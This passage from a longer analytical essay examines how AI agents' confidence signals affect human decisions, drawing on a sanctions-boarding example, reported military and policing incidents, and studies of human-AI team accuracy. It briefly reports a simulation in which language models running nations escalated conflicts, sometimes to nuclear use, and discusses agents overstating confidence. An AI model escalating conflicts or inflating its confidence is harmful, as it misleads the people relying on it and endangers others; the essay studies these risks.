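Higher stakes also make small errors near the top of the scale more harmful. If the ship belongs to a nuclear-armed state, the office might set the loss from a wrongful boarding at 49, and boarding would then be the better choice only above 98%. An agent that reports 99% when the true probability is 95% would lead the team to board, with an expected loss of 2.45 instead of the 0.95 expected from not boarding. This four-point overstatement adds 1.5 to the expected loss, three times as much as the earlier twenty-point overstatement did.

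The analyst usually has a third option: checking before she acts. Suppose the original losses still apply, and a closer look at the documents adds a loss of 0.2 but settles the question. If the agent reports 90%, boarding at once has an apparent expected loss of 0.4, so she checks, and the agent's overstatement does no harm. If it reports 97%, the apparent expected loss is only 0.12, so she boards without checking. If the true probability is 70%, her expected loss is then 1.2. Exaggeration is most dangerous when it persuades people not to check, or when they have no time to check.

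Nobody can measure the cost of real incidents as precisely, but investigators can often tell where the signal failed. The agent's estimate may be wrong, or what the agent displays may not match what it computed. The signal may change as people forward the verdict up the chain and leave out the doubts. The person who decides may also misread the signal or disregard it.

### The false report on a Chinese ship

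An event much like the ship example happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Almost everything public about the episode comes from their anonymous sources.

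According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot with intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings in the standard format for an official intelligence report, and circulated the report.

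The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of CNN's text, four sources described the plan to intercept, two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two sources said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation did not go ahead.

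Several facts that would help show where the failure occurred are not public. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew of the error. How confident the chatbot sounded is not public either. It may have stated the identification without hedging, in which case its expressed confidence was wrong as well as its estimate, or it may have hedged and the analyst may have left the hedge out.

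The clearest failure came when the claim was passed up the chain. An official format is itself a confidence signal because, as Ynet points out, military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The officers who received the report apparently did not know until they investigated that the claim came from a chatbot, which would have been obvious on the analyst's screen. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it probably made the claim more convincing. Suppose the chatbot's answer deserved 40% confidence and readers gave a standard report 90%. With the sanctions office's original costs, the change of format alone would have cost 2 units, four times as much as the twenty-point overstatement.

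News coverage of the story became more certain in much the same way. CNN wrote of components of a nuclear weapons programme, but TechRadar's later headline described the false report as having put "nuclear arms on board".

The final check worked, but the next false report could get through if someone made that check only because they happened to have doubts. If officials always trace the evidence before they board a foreign ship, the military had a working safeguard, although it operated very late. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites several US officials who say that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. One source also claims that "hallucinations", invented statements that a model presents as fact, have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several sources think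 younger analysts trust AI tools too readily. These are impressions without numbers, and the one about younger analysts may only reflect what older colleagues tend to think, so experiments on why people defer to machines are a better guide.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials initially reported at least 168 deaths, a UN fact-finding mission later reported 157, and press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation put the number of children killed at 123. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's compound. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), satellite images show that a wall separated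 the school from the base by 2016, and the school had its own website.

The best-supported finding is that US intelligence records still listed the site as a military facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts from Bloomberg's reporting that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The analyst's well-founded doubt never reached the people choosing targets, whereas in the Chinese ship case a claim gained confidence as it moved up the chain.

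Maven's part in the strike is less clear. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so what is known of the findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (23 October 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

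The available reporting does not show that software chose the target by itself, as The New Indian Express points out, and David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. No one has shown whether Maven displayed a confidence figure, a rank or nothing at all beside the site. Military Times describes Anthropic's Claude as the part of Maven that ranks targets and drafts legal justifications, but does not connect it to the choice of this school. It also puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%. That rate is for objects in imagery, so a commander could learn little from it about whether a site in the database still belongs to the military.

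In March, before the accounts of the investigation appeared, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who blamed people. The later accounts fit that view better than the headlines suggest, because people let the records go out of date and other people then relied on the software to detect the outdated records.

If the officials' description is right, staff at Central Command took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. That would have been reasonable if the software compared every record against recent images. Without that comparison, an unflagged record would have looked the same on the screen even though it had not been checked. After the strike, Palantir built tools to review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had not been doing this before, or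 not well enough. The signal failed in its passage, because the analyst's note went astray, and in its use. Whether Maven's estimate or its expression also failed will remain unknown unless the Pentagon publishes what was on the screen.

Time pressure made a careful check less likely. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if 99% of the target records had been correct, about ten would have been wrong. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalize targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, accepts no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also says that targeting withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism,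 and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A commander who wanted a second opinion on the school might have had few specialists to ask.

Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate the Minab strike and the aborted boarding. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators also want to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often such errors happen.

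### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have revealed much more about two older cases involving Patriot, an air defence system that can detect, classify and engage targets largely by itself. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot.

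According to the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a symbol on the battery crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

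The estimate was wrong because the classification rules were too broad. They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile used around the world, when the crew needed rules suited to the threat from Iraq. The system also expressed the estimate poorly. A symbol looks the same whether the track fits the definition of a missile closely or only just falls within it, so the crew could not see how doubtful the classification was. The inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognizing a false alarm. It also judged that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

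The crew's use of the signal is harder to fault. A crew that waits while a real missile approaches may die. If they weigh their own deaths and a friendly aircrew's equally, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a missile is above 50%, and everything on the display indicated that it was much higher. The inquiry accepted that they had followed their rules of engagement.

The American review, the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of major combat, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, so false alarms could accumulate as they do among the Army's network alerts. If the system misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones,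 and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, the displays and the training.

### Face matches that police took for identifications

Police in the United States have repeatedly arrested the wrong person after a facial-recognition search. The software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs and ranks the candidates by similarity. A similarity score is not the probability that the candidate committed the crime, or even that he is the person in the picture. If a search of five million photographs wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, it will return about five innocent people. Even if the culprit is also in the database and matches, any one of the six candidates has only about a one in six chance of being him. If the culprit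 isn't in the database, all the matches are wrong, however high their scores.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a man stealing watches in a video. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020) describes the document that detectives received with the match. The document was labeled in capital letters as an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. The detectives treated this as confirmation, but it was weak evidence because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor was judging the same resemblance. The city later paid him $300,000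 and agreed to stop arresting people based solely on a face match.

The warning in this case was very clear, and the failure was in how it was used. In other cases officers have also changed the signal as they passed it on. MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), in *Arrested by AI*, examined 23 police departments that kept detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people identified through face matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Anyone who read that report later, such as a prosecutor or a judge, would have seen a figure with no basis in the software's output.

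The same investigation counted at least eight wrongful arrests. The true number is hard to know because many departments don't disclose their use of the software. The count also leaves out cases in which a match correctly led police to a culprit. The eight arrests therefore show that the error happens and how it affects the people arrested, but not how often it happens per search.

### Sound advice that people ignored

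Mistakes leave less evidence when an agent understates its confidence or a person wrongly disbelieves it. If the analyst lets a guilty ship pass because she distrusts a good agent, the cargo reaches its buyer and probably no one investigates. Aviation is an exception, because investigators recover recordings of the machine's output and the crew's speech.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Russian crew received an instruction to climb. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late and did not know about this instruction, told them to descend. The co-pilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The cargo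 plane's crew followed their own system's instruction and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation, in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), listed the crew's decision to act against the system among the immediate causes of the accident. It also found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The system's estimate and the way it was expressed were both correct. The failure came when the crew had to use it, with seconds to choose between two confident instructions and no clear rule about which to follow.

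In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how often people are wrong to overrule a machine in a routine state decision. They studied judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and then decide whether to release a defendant before trial. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

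This is good evidence that under-reliance leads to worse outcomes, although the researchers measured only misconduct before trial, and a judge may have other legitimate concerns. The result for the best judges matters too, because a ban on overrides would stop most judges from making things worse but would also block the few who had noticed something the algorithm missed. An office would do better to identify those judges. Their own confidence might help, if it is higher when they are right.

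### Escalation between states

The deaths, arrests and misdirected operations described above happened, even where people dispute the machine's share in them. A war between states caused by a wrong confidence signal is still hypothetical. The argument for expecting one is that a state could act on a false report with high apparent confidence, the other state would see an unprovoked attack and respond, and neither would have time to discover the mistake. The evidence indicates that US forces came close to boarding the Chinese ship. One of CNN's sources said the report on the ship "almost started a war", which goes further than the evidence, because nobody knows how China would have reacted.

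The United States made a similar mistake in 1993, when it accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none, as Tyler (1993) reported in *No Chemical Arms Aboard China Ship*. China protested bitterly, but there was no fighting. The case shows that intelligence services can make this kind of error without AI, and that it need not escalate. However, it is only one case, and China agreed to the inspection. Armed Americans boarding without consent in the middle of a war would have been a much greater provocation.

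In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told the BBC that the system gave the alert its highest level of reliability (Aksenov, 2013, *Stanislav Petrov: The man who may have saved the world*). He reported a malfunction anyway, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. People cite the episode as proof both that wrong confidence signals are dangerous and that human judgment contains the danger. It supports the first claim better, because one officer's good judgment on one night is weak evidence that other officers would judge as well.

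Experiments add little so far. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight simulated nations. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced those five. More importantly, no person took part in the decisions, so the study cannot show how commanders would respond to an agent's overstated confidence.

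The three senators also argue that repeated errors could undermine confidence in American intelligence among the public and allies. This is plausible, but they offer no measurement of it. A loss of trust could also lead officials to disregard sound warnings, which is the same harm that understated confidence can cause.

An office can account for the possibility of war without knowing its probability by including the danger in the harm of a wrongful boarding. This is how that harm rose from 4 to 49 and the threshold from 80% to 98%. The office should then also reconsider the harm of letting the ship pass. If the ship may be carrying parts for a nuclear weapon, letting it pass is far worse than missing an ordinary sanctions case. If both harms rise by the same factor, the threshold stays at 80%, but each wrong signal does more harm.

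## Deciding whether a human and an agent should judge together

An office can prevent some of these losses by letting either the analyst or the agent judge alone. If accuracy is all that matters, pairing them is worthwhile only when the pair is more accurate than its better member, which is called complementarity. Pairs often fall short of this, even when both members know something useful.

### How often teams beat their better member

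*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI system working alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite the difference as a Hedges' g of −0.23, just under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks went better. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone outperformed the AI system and to lose when the system outperformed the person. One likely reason is that the person usually made the final decision, and someone who performs worse than the system has trouble telling which of its answers to reject.

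The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people the system's confidence. This result is only weak evidence against confidence signals in general, because it averages informative signals together with misleading ones.

Guo and colleagues also credit the meta-analysis with finding that only 30% of studies achieved complementarity. That figure may instead come from an earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021). *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Li and Steyvers, reports that 16 of the 53 studies in that review achieved complementarity. Either way, complementarity is possible, but an office shouldn't assume it.

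Later work has mostly tried to explain the mixed results. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) conclude that teams do better when people understand when to rely on the AI system and question its recommendations. They cite clinical teams in which the clinicians had learned to question the AI system's output, and which then outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI system alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis end in mid-2023, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate may differ for current language models. A stronger AI system would not necessarily raise that rate, because teams tended to do worse than the AI system alone when it was the better judge.

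### What two people gain by sharing confidence

The clearest account of when a pair wins comes from research on people. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of participants two very brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each participant privately chose the display that contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply his or her choices improved as the contrast difference grew. (This is skill at the task itself, not metacognitive sensitivity.)

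In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar sensitivities did better together than their stronger member did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one participant's display on some trials, and the benefit disappeared on those trials. When the weaker member had less than about 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger member alone.

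Two further experiments tested what pairs needed to outperform their better member. They failed to do so when they could exchange only their choices, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. They succeeded when they could talk, even without ever learning the answer. The benefit therefore depended on sharing confidence case by case and did not require feedback. This is encouraging for offices that rarely find out whether a verdict was right, but it depends on both members' confidence being informative, which an office cannot check without knowing outcomes.

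The model behind these results treats each member as having a noisy reading of the evidence. In the ship example, a positive reading would favour "prohibited" and a negative one "legal". A member's confidence is the size of the reading divided by the noise that usually affects it. The pair adds the two confidences, keeping their signs, and adopts the verdict that the total favours. The evidence in the two readings adds up in full, whereas independent noise partly cancels and grows only by a factor of √2. If the members' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's sensitivity is therefore:

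(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

The pair does better than its stronger member alone only if the weaker member has more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger one's sensitivity. If the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1.0 and the weaker one 0.8, the pair reaches 1.27. If the weaker one has only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the stronger member alone. If the stronger member is right on 84% of cases of a given difficulty, the weaker one must be right on more than about 66% of them for the pair to do better. If the stronger member is right on 95%, the weaker one must be right on more than about 75%.

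A weak member can make the pair perform worse than its better member because the model gives both members' confidence the same weight. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. When one umpire says he is sure, the other cannot tell whether his colleague saw a large overstep with poor eyesight or a small one with good eyesight. If the umpires could communicate the reading and its reliability separately, the pair's sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below the better member's. For sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3, it would be 1.04. The pairs in the 2010 experiments did worse than this when the members' sensitivities differed widely.

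An office can supply some of the missing information by recording how often each member is right. It can then give less weight to the less accurate member, and it can do this as easily for an agent as for a person.

A pair that does worse than its stronger member may still be a sensible choice if nobody knows which member is stronger. For example, members with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3 would be right on 84% and 62% of the same cases. An office that picked one of them by coin toss would average 73%, while the pair would reach 82%.

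These experiments used simple visual judgments, so a sanctions office cannot adopt the 41% limit directly. The model also assumes that the two members' noise is independent, which will often be untrue when an analyst and an agent read the same files.

### What inflated confidence does to the pair

Bahrami and colleagues assumed that both members use the same scale. Their model can also show what happens when they don't, although the following extension is simple arithmetic and nobody has tested it as such. Suppose the agent multiplies its confidence by *k* before reporting it, and the pair still adds the two figures. If *s*₁ is the person's sensitivity and *s*₂ the agent's, the pair's sensitivity becomes:

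(*s*₁ + *k* × *s*₂) / √(1 + *k*²)

The last column of the table shows how often the pair is right on cases where a member with a sensitivity of 1.0 is right 84% of the time.

| Person | Agent | *k* | Pair's sensitivity | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.27 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.92 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 79% |
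| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.06 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.11 | 87% |

If the person has a sensitivity of 1.0 and the agent 0.5, the pair reaches 1.06 when their confidence scales are aligned, slightly better than the person alone. If the agent triples its confidence, the pair falls to 0.79, worse than the person alone. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from the pair following the agent when it should follow the person. In this example, the pair does worse than the person whenever the agent inflates its confidence by more than a third (*k* > 1.33). The pair can tolerate more inflation from a stronger agent. With sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.8, *k* would have to exceed about 4.4 before the pair did worse than the person.

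The last two rows show that if the agent is the stronger member, tripling its confidence slightly improves the pair's accuracy. The best value of *k* is the agent's sensitivity divided by the person's, here 2, because the better judge's confidence should count for more. An overconfident agent can therefore improve the verdicts by accident, but an office still shouldn't want one, because it also needs the true probability to decide whether to act. A verdict of "prohibited" may be more likely right than wrong and still fall short of the 80% probability that justifies sending a boarding party.

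### Following the more confident member

The simplest way to combine two judgments is to adopt the verdict of whoever is more confident. When there are only two possible verdicts, this gives the same result as adding the confidences, because the sum of a positive and a negative number takes the sign of the one with the larger magnitude. The rule therefore has the same weaknesses as the model, including vulnerability to a weak or overconfident member.

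The rule of following the more confident member does not require discussion. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people do the same kind of contrast task alone, put their confidence ratings on a common scale, and then paired the people for analysis only. Following the more confident member of each pair was correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member, and it helped in 18 of the 19 pairs. Following the most confident of three people raised the figure to 71.9%.

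Koriat then turned to questions that most people get wrong. When two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong, because people's confidence follows the popular answer rather than the truth. Koriat found the same pattern in judgments of lines and shapes. On pairs of figures that most participants judged correctly, following the more confident person gave 85.9% correct decisions, compared with 82.5% for the better member. On pairs that most participants misjudged, following the more confident person gave 19.9%, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 25.2% for the worse one. Following the *less* confident person would have worked best on those pairs, at 31.9%, but nobody could do so without knowing beforehand which pairs most people would misjudge.

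An adversary can deliberately create deceptive cases, in which the wrong answer looks obvious. If a smuggler forges a full set of port records, the team member who accepts them will probably sound surer than the one who has a vague doubt.

*Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested the rule on 29 pairs of men who were not matched for ability. The rule beat the better member only when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity, a stricter limit than the model's 41%. Pairs who saw each other's ratings and decided for themselves did about as well as the rule when their abilities were similar, and better when they were not. They learned whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, which the rule does not take into account, and tended to follow that member.

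Participants in that study found out the correct answer after every decision, so they had many chances to learn this. An analyst who hears the outcome of one case in fifty would have far fewer.

*Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* tested the same rule with an AI system whose judgments were based on data from other human subjects. The system may therefore have shared more of the participants' mistakes than an agent built from different evidence would.

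### When a less accurate agent is the better partner

Offices usually choose an agent by its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that this can lead them to pick the wrong one. In their model, a person who is right with probability *c* sees an agent's verdict and confidence. She follows the agent when its confidence is above a switch-point, the level at which the agent is exactly as likely to be right as she is, and otherwise keeps her own answer. If the agent's accuracy is θ, the team's accuracy is:

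*c* × [θ × Φ(*r*) + (1 − θ) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + θ × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *r* = (logit *c* − logit θ)/*d* − *d*/2, and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *d* is the agent's metacognitive sensitivity, expressed as the distance between its typical confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(*r*) is the share of the agent's correct verdicts that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong ones that do.

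Suppose the analyst is right on 70% of ships and can choose between two agents. The first is right on 80% of ships, but its confidence is a poor guide to which ones (an AUC of 0.6). The second is right on only 70%, but its confidence has an AUC of 0.9. The second agent's confidence falls below the switch-point on about 37 ships in 100, including 25 of the 30 it misjudges. The analyst decides those 37 herself and gets about 26 right. The agent is right on about 57 of the other 63, so the team gets about 83 right. With the first agent, the team gets 80 right, the same as that agent alone.

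Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, each randomly assigned one of five AI assistants. Participants watched coloured dots move for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw their assistant's answer and confidence and could revise their own answer.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
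|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People were right 78% of the time with the assistant that was right only 55% of the time, which was more often than with any of the 66% assistants whose AUC was 0.89 or less. The 55% assistant's confidence showed almost perfectly when it was wrong, so people could ignore it at those times.

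This is good evidence that the effect exists, but the assistant used in the experiment was unrealistically good. The language models described earlier had AUCs of about 0.78 and 0.83 on multiple-choice and trivia questions. In the experiment, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two percentage points. An office comparing two ordinary agents should therefore look at both accuracy and AUC, and not give up much accuracy for a small improvement in sensitivity.

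The model also assumes that the person knows how the agent's confidence relates to its accuracy and always uses that knowledge correctly. More importantly, the version above assumes that her own accuracy stays the same whatever the agent's confidence. If the ships that are hard for the agent are also hard for her, she will get fewer than 26 of those 37 right. When the person is only guessing, the model gives no reason to prefer a sensitive agent, because she should then always follow the agent, so only its accuracy matters.

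### Combining two judgments by their record

In their conference paper, Li and Steyvers combined judgments that people and image classifiers had already made, using a method an office could copy. For each level of confidence, they calculated how often each member had been right and used that share in place of the stated confidence. They then followed whichever member had the higher share. Across 4,000 pairings, the accuracy their model predicted correlated at 0.92 with the actual accuracy. Sensitivity helped whether it was the person's or the classifier's, so an office could also gain by choosing analysts who know when they are unsure.

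Such relabelling, which would repair Agent B's inflated figures, also lowers those of a weak member who sounds sure, because his record at "90%" will be poor. However, this requires enough past cases with known outcomes, and they must resemble the present ones. (Computing a usable confidence figure for an agent is a separate problem.)

Adopting the more confident member's judgment gives the team a verdict but not a confidence level. Suppose the agent says "prohibited" at 90%, the analyst says "legal" at 85%, and each has been right about that often when reporting that confidence. The rule adopts "prohibited", and someone could mistakenly report the agent's 90% as the team's confidence. If half of such ships carry prohibited cargo and the two judgments are independent, the office can combine them using their odds. The agent's odds are 9 to 1 for "prohibited" and the analyst's are about 5.7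 to 1 against, so the combined odds are 9 divided by 5.7, or about 1.6 to 1 for "prohibited". That is a 61% probability, well below the 80% at which the office would board, so the team should let the ship pass or check further, although the agent's 90% alone would have met the threshold.

If the analyst had agreed with the agent with 85% confidence, multiplying their odds would give 51 to 1, or 98%. Assuming independence is most dangerous when the two agree. If both relied on the same forged port record, her agreement adds almost no evidence, and the correct probability may be no higher than before she looked.

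### When both are wrong about the same cases

When two members give the same wrong answer, no rule for choosing between them can correct it. In the table, each member is right on 80% of cases, each case has two possible verdicts, and the correlation between the members' errors varies. A correlation of 0 means their errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they are always wrong together.

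| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy if the team settles 3 in 4 disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 6% | 83% | 82% |

If the human's and the agent's errors are independent, the team is eight percentage points more accurate than either member alone, even though it settles a quarter of its disagreements wrongly. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the team gains less than two points, and it would gain only about three even with perfect confidence signals.

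In Koriat's study, on the items that most people got right, the more confident of two people beat the less confident one by 6.6 points. When the same person did the task twice, a week apart, their more confident answers beat their less confident ones by only 2.7 points. Two people's answers were almost uncorrelated (0.02), whereas one person's two answers correlated at 0.63. Running the same agent twice and keeping its more confident answer would probably help little for the same reason.

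Guo and colleagues try to calculate how correlated two members' errors can be before no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better member. Their proof assumes two possible verdicts, bell-shaped evidence with equal spread for both members, and confidence that is not badly miscalibrated. For two equally accurate members near chance level, the limit roughly equals their accuracy. They apply this result to members who are right 80% of the time and get a limit of 0.8, but 80% is far from chance. Their fuller approximation gives 3.2 for the same members, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also state that near-perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but a limit equal to accuracy would rise as the members improved. An office should not use these formulas to approve or reject a team.

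Their analysis of 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers is more useful. The 2,153 pairs below their estimated limit gained an average of 4.2 points over the better member, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. This supports the general claim that shared errors remove most of the benefit of judging together, even if the exact limit is doubtful.

The bounds do not cover cases where members produce a new answer through discussion. For example, the analyst might mention that the ship sat too low in the water for its declared cargo, which could prompt the agent to search for an unrecorded stop. Unal's results with pairs who could talk suggest this exception may be important.

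An office can estimate its own ceiling from past cases with known outcomes that the analyst and the agent judged separately. Choosing between their judgments cannot correct the share of cases that both got wrong. If that share is nearly as large as the better member's error rate, the office should give the two members different evidence before it spends money on better confidence displays. In the ship case, they already have some different evidence, because the agent reads port records and the analyst has satellite pictures. At Minab, by contrast, staff reportedly expected the software to catch outdated intelligence that the software itself relied on.

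### What alignment can and cannot add

An example supports Benjamin's claim that teams probably need aligned expression to reach their full capacity. Suppose the analyst knows the routes of half the ships well. She is right on 95% of those ships and 60% of the rest, which is 77.5% overall, and she reports her confidence as 95% or 60% accordingly. She works with Agent A from the earlier example, which is right on 80% of ships and always reports 80%. If the team follows whoever is more confident, it uses her verdict on the routes she knows and the agent's on the others, and gets 87.5% right. If Agent A instead reports 99% every time, the team always follows it and gets 80% right, a loss of 7.5 percentage points even though both members judge as accurately as before.

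Studies of people support the same conclusion, although less strongly. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same word or number can stand for different degrees of uncertainty in different people. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs who came to use the same vocabulary for confidence gained more accuracy. For example, both members might use degrees of "sure", while a less aligned pair would mix "sure" with "know". This is a correlation, and pairs who work well together may also come to talk alike.

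Bang and colleagues rescaled each pair's confidence ratings so that both members had the same average and spread. This slightly helped pairs of similar ability but slightly hurt pairs of different ability, because it removed the difference in confidence between the better and the worse judge. If the two members' ratings were truly aligned, the weaker member would report lower confidence on average. Making an agent sound about as confident as its human colleague would therefore be the wrong kind of alignment unless the two were about equally good.

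The claim is too strong if taken strictly. In the extended Bahrami model, a pair in which the agent is twice as sensitive as the person does slightly better when the agent triples its confidence than when the scales match. A team can also manage with different scales if each member knows how to translate the other's. A pair with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3 does worse than its better member even though both use the same scale. This pair needs a record of who is more reliable. Benjamin also speaks of coordinating confidence, and if that includes weighting members by their reliability, his claim fits these results better. In a further use, mentioned in the Santa Fe Institute abstract, partners decide from each other's confidence who should take which task. None of these models cover that use.

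Shared errors are a harder problem. Suppose Agent A is still right on 80% of ships overall, but is right on 95% of those on routes the analyst knows and 65% of the rest. Its constant 80% confidence is still perfectly calibrated across all ships, and the team still follows it whenever she is unsure, but the team now gets only 80% right, the same as the agent alone. Teaching the agent to report 95% and 65% for the two kinds of ship would not raise the team's accuracy, because the agent is already at least as good as she is on both. It would at least show the office that both members are unsure about the same half of the ships, so the office would know to send those to someone with different evidence.

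## Getting a reliable confidence estimate from the agent

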